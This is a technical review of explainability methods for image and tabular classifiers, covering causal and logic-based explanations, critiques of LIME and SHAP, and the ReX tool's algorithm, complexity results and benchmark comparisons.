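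Using the average over all four images as the baseline changes the scores to 1/8 per pixel under the either-pixel rule and 3/8 per pixel under the both-pixels rule, but the difference reflects only how common the label is (three of the four images under the first rule, one under the second). A better remedy is to add a score for the pair, v(both) − v(pixel 1) − v(pixel 2) + v(neither), which is −1 if either pixel is enough and +1 if both are needed. With many features, though, there are very many pairs and larger groups to score.

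Halpern's explanations identify which pixels guarantee the label, but not how strongly each pixel supports it. If pixel 1 alone gives the label with 99% confidence and pixel 2 alone with 51%, each still counts as a full explanation. A single explanation can also mislead. Someone who hears only "pixel 1 is on" may expect the label to disappear when pixel 1 goes off, which is wrong under the either-pixel rule.

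### Testing scores for necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal and colleagues tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient for a model's output. They used three datasets: Adult-Income (whether a person earns over $50,000; 8 features), LendingClub (whether a borrower repays; 8 features) and German-Credit (whether a borrower is a good risk; 20 features). For 200 random inputs from each, they took the top three features and searched for counterfactual examples, which are altered inputs that get a different output. They searched with DiCE, which looks for a varied set of examples, and WachterCF, their version of an earlier method that looks for examples close to the original input.

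If N is the number of inputs and nCF is the number of counterfactuals requested for each, their two measures are:

necessity = (counterfactuals found by changing only this feature) / (nCF × N)

sufficiency = (counterfactuals found by changing any features − counterfactuals found with this feature fixed) / (nCF × N)

In German-Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always produced a counterfactual. Sufficiency was close to zero in German-Credit and Adult-Income. LendingClub has one dominant feature, a loan grade that the company bases partly on credit scores. LIME ranked it first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature almost always produced one counterfactual, but sufficiency in LendingClub was still below 20% with DiCE.

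Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary, with some exceptions. In another test, on a hospital-admission model with 222 features, LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second. For about a quarter of patients, that third feature was the triage nurse's severity rating. LIME and SHAP scores were almost uncorrelated on this model. LIME gave the most weight to patients' complaints, while SHAP gave the most to demographic details, so someone checking the model for fairness could reach opposite conclusions depending on which method they used.

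These results are a reason not to read "most important" as "changing this would change the decision" or "this alone secures the decision". They are weaker evidence that the rankings are wrong. The German-Credit comparison is between one feature and seventeen, and seventeen can be expected to have more effect. The necessity measure also counts only distinct counterfactuals. A yes/no feature has one alternative value, so if the test requires eight counterfactuals, the feature's necessity cannot exceed 1/8 even when changing it always reverses the decision.

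The sufficiency measure is stricter than the probability β that it stands in for, because it uses a search that needs to find only one exception, however rare. In the three-pixel cat classifier described earlier, switching on pixel 1 gives the label "cat" in 3/4 of images. But if all three pixels are on and the test holds pixel 1 fixed, the search can remove the label by switching off the other two. With one counterfactual requested, the measured sufficiency is then zero.

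Mothilal and colleagues also acknowledge that using median values as SHAP's baseline may have put it at a disadvantage. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) raise a broader objection in *Null importance*. They argue that "importance" covers several different notions, and that researchers should not benchmark methods against each other unless the methods target the same one. LIME and SHAP do not aim to find necessary features, but many users assume they do, and the test is fair for those users.

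### Explanations that guarantee the output

Logic-based explanations are sets of features, without scores. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the remaining features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that one could change, leaving the rest fixed, to get a different output.

Joao Marques-Silva, a computer scientist at the University of Lleida and one of the main developers of this approach, gives an example in a 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A small decision tree with four yes/no features outputs 1 for a certain input. Features 1 and 4 together guarantee this output, and so do features 3 and 4, so each pair is an abductive explanation. The output can change if feature 4 changes, or if features 1 and 3 both change, so feature 4 alone is one contrastive explanation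 and features 1 and 3 together are another. An abductive explanation always contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, because otherwise the output could change while the features that guarantee it stayed the same.

Kelly and Chockler prove that abductive explanations are the same as causal explanations when K contains every possible input. In that case, the causal sufficiency condition requires the chosen features to produce the output whatever values the other features take, which is the abductive requirement. Both definitions require minimality. If the features are also independent, the necessity condition follows from Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 1. Kelly and Chockler also find that contrastive explanations correspond to actual causes. In the two-pixel example, the last column of the table gives both.

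The accounts can differ when K is smaller. The logic-based approach has a version for complex models that checks only a sample of inputs, and of these it uses only the ones that already have the chosen values. The causal definition instead sets those values by intervention in every context. Suppose the label requires both pixels to be on, and the sample contains one image with both on and one with both off. "Pixel 1 is on" passes the logic-based test because the only sampled image with pixel 1 on has the label, but it fails the causal test because switching on pixel 1 in the other image does not produce the label.

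A guarantee over every input is hard to achieve for photographs. As in the ladybug example, a small patch may not guarantee the label even against other parts of the same picture, let alone against every possible pattern of noise. Logic-based explanations can also be impractical to compute. Marques-Silva's survey of progress up to 2022 puts neural networks among the models with this problem, though he lists efficient methods for decision trees and workable ones for random forests. Kelly and Chockler's claim that logic-based methods are practical only for monotonic or linear models is therefore too strong.

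### The criticism of SHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues have used abductive explanations to criticize SHAP. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva, 2023) argued that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. An earlier critique, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), argued that the game-theoretic setup does not suit how people use the scores.

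*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two on/off features. If feature 1 is on, the output is 1. If feature 1 is off, the output is 3/2 when feature 2 is on and −1/2 when feature 2 is off. The input to explain has both features on, so the output is 1, and feature 1 alone guarantees it.

If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. Learning feature 1 first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1. Learning it after feature 2 lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. The two changes cancel, so feature 1 gets a Shapley value of 0. Feature 2 gets 1/4, although switching it off would not change this output. Létoffé and colleagues respond to the objection that such step-like models are unrealistic by describing a continuous model with the same problem.

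SHAP's calculation is correct here, since its scores divide up the gap between this output and the average, and learning that feature 2 is on does raise the expected output. Raskutti and colleagues' framework allows this kind of defense, because they hold that no single definition of importance is correct for every question. But the example is still a problem for the way people use SHAP. A user who reads feature 1's score of zero as "feature 1 makes no difference" would be wrong, because switching feature 1 off changes the output from 1 to 3/2.

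Létoffé and colleagues also quote the defense that SHAP has contributed to discoveries in many fields and that its original paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that popularity does not prove that a method is rigorous. That is true, but constructed examples cannot show how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

*The Explanation Game* (2025), by the same group, attributes the fault to SHAP's choice of v, not to Shapley values themselves. It instead sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output and to 0 otherwise. In the example above, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

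This repair loses much of what made attribution attractive. The new scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so for a price of exactly $190,000 the garden and the busy road would each get 1/2. The repair also doesn't help with the two pixels, which still get 1/2 each under both rules.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features ranked by SHAP with those ranked by nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the new scores, on eleven datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" is too strong for the smaller datasets. The disagreement also counts as an error by SHAP only if one already accepts their standard of relevance.

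### Explanations as guides to action

Sander Beckers's *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) classifies explanations by what they help people do. Beckers considers feature attribution appropriate for understanding a model's own behavior. Someone who wants to act on an explanation needs more than feature attribution, because changing one feature in the world may change others.

In his example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal the initial deposit plus 30% of income, and customers with savings above 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a model might treat the box as sufficient for a loan, but renting one would not help an applicant.

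For Beckers, a sufficient explanation gives conditions that guarantee the outcome, such as savings of 45,001, while a counterfactual explanation gives a change that would reverse an outcome that has already occurred. Suppose the bank has refused an applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 10,000, and hence savings of 25,000. Raising her savings to 35,001 would have been enough. So would raising her income by slightly more than 20,000, because her savings would have risen too. A method that treats income and savings as independent would put the required increase in income at over 50,000.

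An actual cause is a past fact that helps explain the outcome. Beckers describes it, roughly, as a part of a good sufficient explanation, where at least one other value of that part would not have made the explanation better.

Beckers also distinguishes degrees of sufficiency. Suppose an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 give an applicant savings of 40,000 and guarantee her a loan if nobody interferes with anything else. This explanation satisfies Halpern's sufficiency condition. But after hearing it, she might spend 20,000 of her savings, and the bank would then refuse her. A stricter notion, which Beckers calls direct sufficiency, requires the outcome to hold whatever happens to the other variables. As a compromise, he proposes that the explanation also list the variables that people must not change, in this case savings.

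Many of these distinctions disappear if the input features do not affect one another, and Beckers criticizes work on explainable AI for relying on that assumption. Chockler and Halpern make this assumption about pixels. It does little harm when the question is how a classifier responds to an image file, because masking one pixel does not change its neighbors. But an applicant deciding whether to earn more or save more cannot rely on it, because earning more can also affect how much they save.

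## Computing causal explanations: the ReX tool, its tests and the disputes about it

ReX is an open-source tool that searches for causal explanations of an image classifier's output by masking parts of the image. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and compares it with other tools.

ReX looks for a single-context explanation, which is simpler than an explanation in Halpern's sense. It is a set of pixels for which the classifier still gives the original label when those pixels keep their values and a fixed neutral value replaces all the others, and no smaller set within it does the same. This definition uses only one context, the fully masked image, whereas Halpern's uses a set K of contexts. If the fully masked image gets the original label, the explanation is the empty set.

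### Why exact answers are out of reach

Checking condition 1 takes one run of the classifier. Condition 2 is harder to check because a candidate is minimal only if no smaller set keeps the label, and 1,000 pixels have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is a single-context explanation is co-NP-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in co-NP, the class of yes/no problems for which a "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves any co-NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

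The proof starts from a known co-NP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula is false for every assignment of values to its variables. Each pixel stands for a variable, which is true if the pixel is visible and false if it is masked. The classifier gives the label if either the formula is true or all pixels are visible, but not both. If the formula is never true, only the full image gets the label, so the set of all pixels is an explanation. If some assignment makes the formula true, either a smaller set of pixels gets the label or the full image does not, so the set of all pixels is not an explanation.

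With real classifiers, revealing more of an image can remove the label. If it never did, the problem would be easy, because it would be enough to try masking each chosen pixel by itself.

Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2003), in *Complexity Results for Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, had found that Halpern and Pearl's original definition is harder still. In general, recognizing an explanation is at roughly the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and deciding whether one exists is at the third. The hierarchy orders classes of problems by difficulty, with NP and co-NP on the first level. The image problem is easier partly because the pixels do not affect one another.

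### How ReX searches

ReX settles for an approximation. It first ranks the pixels by responsibility, a measure of causal influence that Chockler and Halpern introduced in 2004. In the version used here,

responsibility of a pixel = 1 / (size of the smallest explanation that contains it)

and a pixel that belongs to no explanation scores 0. In the three-pixel cat classifier described earlier, "cat" requires pixel 1 and at least one of pixels 2 and 3. If all three are on and masking switches a pixel off, the single-context explanations are pixels 1 and 2, and pixels 1 and 3. Every pixel then has a responsibility of 1/2, although only pixel 1 is indispensable. The Shapley values, 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, do show that difference.

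Exact responsibility is also intractable, so ReX estimates it from larger pieces of the image:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles and run the classifier on each combination of visible and masked rectangles. Leaving out the full image and the fully masked one, there are 14.
2. Score each rectangle by its responsibility. If one rectangle keeps the label by itself, it scores 1. If two are needed together, each scores 1/2.
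3. Cut the rectangles that matter into four again and repeat. If two are needed together, keep one fully visible while cutting up the other, then swap. Stop when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same score.
4. Divide each piece's score equally among its pixels. Do all this from 20 random starts and average the results.
5. Begin with a fully masked image and reveal pixels in order of their score until the label returns.

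(The paper's pseudocode for step 2 counts masked rectangles instead of visible ones, and would give the same score in both of the cases mentioned there. The definition and the paper's worked examples agree with the version above.)

The result always satisfies condition 1, because the classifier has just given it the label. It may not be minimal, because ReX does not go back to remove pixels that turned out unnecessary. The number of classifier runs grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

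The method assumes that important pixels lie in important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues accept that this assumption can fail in principle, especially for images designed to fool a classifier, but say they do not see it fail in practice. One of their examples is a photograph of a bus with a person in front of its middle. After 100 random starts, the rear tire has the highest scores and is enough for the classifier to label the image "bus". The front tire is not enough without a small piece of the rear one.

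### The 2026 tests

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three classifiers: ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, which are convolutional networks, and ViT, a vision transformer. The images came from three standard collections (ImageNet, VOC2012 and ECSSD) and a "Photobombing" set, made by pasting black patches onto ImageNet pictures. Most rival tools produce only a ranking or heat map, so the researchers applied step 5 to every tool's ranking. The mean size of the resulting explanations on ImageNet, as a share of the image, was:

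| Tool | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE (random masking) | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

ReX produced the smallest explanations on every classifier and dataset. The paper's figure for their average size, 3% to 5% of the image, is true only of the two convolutional networks. On ViT, the averages ranged from 14% to 22%. KernelSHAP may have done poorly partly because every tool was run with its default settings.

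A second measure, the insertion curve, tracks the classifier's confidence in the label as pixels appear in rank order. A larger area under the curve is better. On ResNet50, ReX had the best score on all four datasets. On ViT, LIME scored higher than ReX on all four, for example 0.73 to 0.69 on ImageNet.

The third measure was overlap with outlines that people had drawn around the main object. On VOC2012 with ResNet50, 64% of ReX's pixels fell inside the outline, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and 30% for LIME. On ECSSD with the same network, Grad-CAM (67%) and LIME (65%) did better than ReX (62%). In the Photobombing pictures, 97% of ReX's pixels lay outside the pasted patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools.

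ReX took about 6 seconds per image, including step 5. Grad-CAM produces its heat map almost instantly, but ReX does not need access to the network's internal layers.

### Size and deletion as yardsticks

ReX is built to find small sufficient sets, so its lead on size is partly due to the choice of measure. The comparison still has some value because step 5 was the same for every tool, so a smaller set means the tool's ranking put enough of the useful pixels near the top.

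But a small set of pixels may keep the label with very low confidence. Kelly and Chockler show a picture that ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, while the sufficient set gets that label with a confidence of only 0.04. They also looked for sets that restore the original confidence exactly and whose removal changes the label. For the washbasin, such a set covered 82% of the image. Across their tests, these sets covered on average about 53% of the image with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM. When the sets only had to keep the label, the figures were about 4% for ReX and 14% for LIME, so ReX's advantage over LIME nearly disappears under the stricter requirement.

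ReX does worse on deletion curves, which track the classifier's confidence as pixels are removed in rank order. By convention, a quick drop is good, so a smaller area under the curve is better. On ImageNet with ResNet50, the area was 0.34 for ReX and 0.10 for GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses the network's gradients. Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor measure because an image can have several explanations, and the label doesn't change until all of them are damaged. Their picture of a starfish contains four separate explanations. For that picture, ReX's ranking scores 0.97 on insertion, which is very good, and 0.32 on deletion, which looks bad.

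This explains why some images have high deletion scores, but not why tools differ on the same images. The researchers suggest that a tool can get a low score only by discarding information about the other explanations, which makes its later deletions close to random. Another reading is that the two curves test different things. Deleting pixels removes a label quickly only if the ranking puts pixels from every explanation near the top, which is closer to necessity than to sufficiency. On this reading, a high deletion score is not evidence against ReX's sufficient sets, but it suggests that the ranking is a poor guide to what would have to change to remove the label.

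### Several explanations of one image

A classification can have an enormous number of explanations. If a classifier requires at least half of an image's pixels to be green and all of them are, every set containing exactly half the pixels is an explanation. An image with 4 pixels has 6 such sets, and one with 20 pixels has 184,756.

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) presents MultEX, which searches ReX's map of scores for separate explanations. It places a circular window on the image, enlarges it if the visible part does not get the label, and then moves it towards areas with higher scores. Once the visible part gets the label, MultEX trims the unnecessary pixels. With ResNet50, it found at least two non-overlapping explanations for 92% of 3,923 ImageNet pictures. The share fell to 48% when each explanation had to keep at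 least 90% of the original confidence.

Additional explanations can expose errors. In one picture labeled "tennis racket", two of the explanations include part of the racket, but a third, which has slightly higher confidence than the others, is a piece of the player's shorts. A tool that stopped after the first explanation could have missed this.

### Medical tests and user studies

*MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) tested the tools on brain scans by comparing each tool's output with a radiologist's outline of the tumor. The test used about 1,250 scan slices in which the classifier had correctly found a tumor. The main standard measure was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. ReX averaged 0.42, Grad-CAM 0.33, SHAP 0.27, LIME 0.16 and RISE 0.10. ReX usually marked one or two regions, while Grad-CAM marked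 nine on average.

This result is encouraging, though the test comes from ReX's own developers and no clinicians judged the outputs. The test also assumes that explanations closer to the radiologist's outline are better. But if a classifier detects tumors using the wrong part of the brain image, an accurate explanation should not match the outline.

The user studies tested methods related to ReX rather than ReX itself. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening cite one by the developers of SAG, an earlier tool for finding multiple explanations. Participants valued having more than one explanation and became more confident in the classification. Greater confidence is not always desirable, as the example of the tennis player's shorts shows. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) reports a study of 18 graduate students that used explanations made of recognizable concepts instead of pixels. Participants who saw sufficient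 conditions reasoned better about the model than those who saw attribution scores, by 8.1% in precision and 3.0% in coverage. This result favors the kind of explanation ReX gives, but the sample is small.

### One context or many

ReX tests sufficiency in a single context, not in every image in K. Chockler and colleagues call explanations defined over a set of contexts "not suitable for our purposes". They argue that requiring the label to hold whatever values the other pixels take makes explanations of images less intuitive.

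They also connect ReX to the causal theory through actual causes. If the fully masked image does not get the original label, a set of pixels is a single-context explanation exactly when the masking of those pixels is an actual cause of the label's absence from that image. This holds because unmasking the set brings the label back, so the masking passes the test for a cause, and the definitions of explanation and cause both require minimality.

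This proof concerns the absence of a label from a blank image, not its presence in the original picture. The two-pixel rules from the previous section show the difference, if masking switches a pixel off. Under the rule where either pixel is enough for the label, each pixel is a single-context explanation, but the actual cause of the label in the original image is the two pixels together. Under the rule where both are needed, the pair is the single-context explanation, but each pixel is an actual cause by itself.

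Other papers from the group claim a closer match to Halpern's definition. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening let K contain every partial masking of the image and treat the test against a blank background as equivalent to his definition. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) also describes the two as equivalent under ReX's assumptions.

Kelly and Chockler's ladybug, described earlier, is a counterexample. The small set of pixels passes ReX's test against a blank background but fails Halpern's sufficiency condition for this K, because uncovering a few more pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt. Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper does not show that passing ReX's test guarantees sufficiency, because it assumes sufficiency in every image and derives necessity from it.

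Kelly and Chockler therefore define a multi-context version and prove that it, too, is co-NP-complete. Their program for approximating it, however, tests only two images at each step. The chosen pixels on a blank background must get the label, and the original picture without those pixels must not. This gives some useful results. When the program removes its chosen pixels from a picture of a colobus monkey, the label becomes "guenon", another monkey, which suggests that the network used those pixels to tell the two apart. But the program does not test the partly revealed images in which the ladybug set failed.

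The choice of background also matters. By default, ReX sets masked pixels to 0 after the image has been prepared for the network, so they are not necessarily black. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* acknowledges that virtually every image ReX creates this way is unlike the network's training data. A sufficient set may therefore partly reflect how the network reacts to such images.

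### Do pixels affect one another?

ReX also assumes that changing one pixel leaves the others as they were. Chockler and Halpern question this assumption with the story of Suzy and Billy's rocks, which they credit to Hall. Both children throw, and Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first. Let ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their hits, and BS for the bottle shattering:

SH = ST
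BH = BT and not SH
BS = SH or BH

(The 2024 paper misprints the second equation as "BH = BT and not BH", which would make Billy's hit depend on itself.)

The bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw, so removing the throw alone does not show that it was a cause. Halpern's definition counts the throw as a cause because it lets one hold BH at its actual value of 0.

Chockler and Halpern then imagine two linked pixels. Both have power, but when the first is on, it forces the second off. The classifier outputs "active" if either is on. If the first pixel lost power, the second would turn on and the output would still be "active".

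A masking tool would report the first pixel here, as Halpern's definition does, but for a different reason. Masking the first pixel in the image file leaves the second one off, so the label disappears, whereas on the real device the label would remain. Chockler and Halpern conclude that good explanations will need to take such links between pixels into account, and that no current approach does.

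Chockler and colleagues defend the causal independence of pixels as an accurate description of images, not just a convenient approximation. Covering some of the data a classifier receives does not alter the rest. If someone stands in front of a bus, the parts of the bus still visible look the same as before. Neighboring pixels are correlated, but only because real objects produced them.

Hana Chockler co-wrote both papers, and their positions are compatible if they address different questions. Independence is a safe assumption about how a classifier responds to a given file, but not about the scene in the picture. For example, asking whether the label would still be "cat" if the cat had turned its head means accounting for its ears and eyes moving together.

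The issue is more pressing for other kinds of data. In their paper on multiple explanations, Chockler and colleagues say that independence does not hold for tabular or spectral data, yet the 2026 paper lists tabular data and spectroscopy among ReX's next applications. *3D ReX* (2025) extended the tool to three-dimensional brain scans, where the argument about masking pixels also applies. Two other papers use responsibility outside imaging. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) uses it to rank the features behind a prediction, and *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) uses it to explain why systems that combine software with physical machinery fail. In such machinery, one variable often affects another, as in the rock-throwing story.
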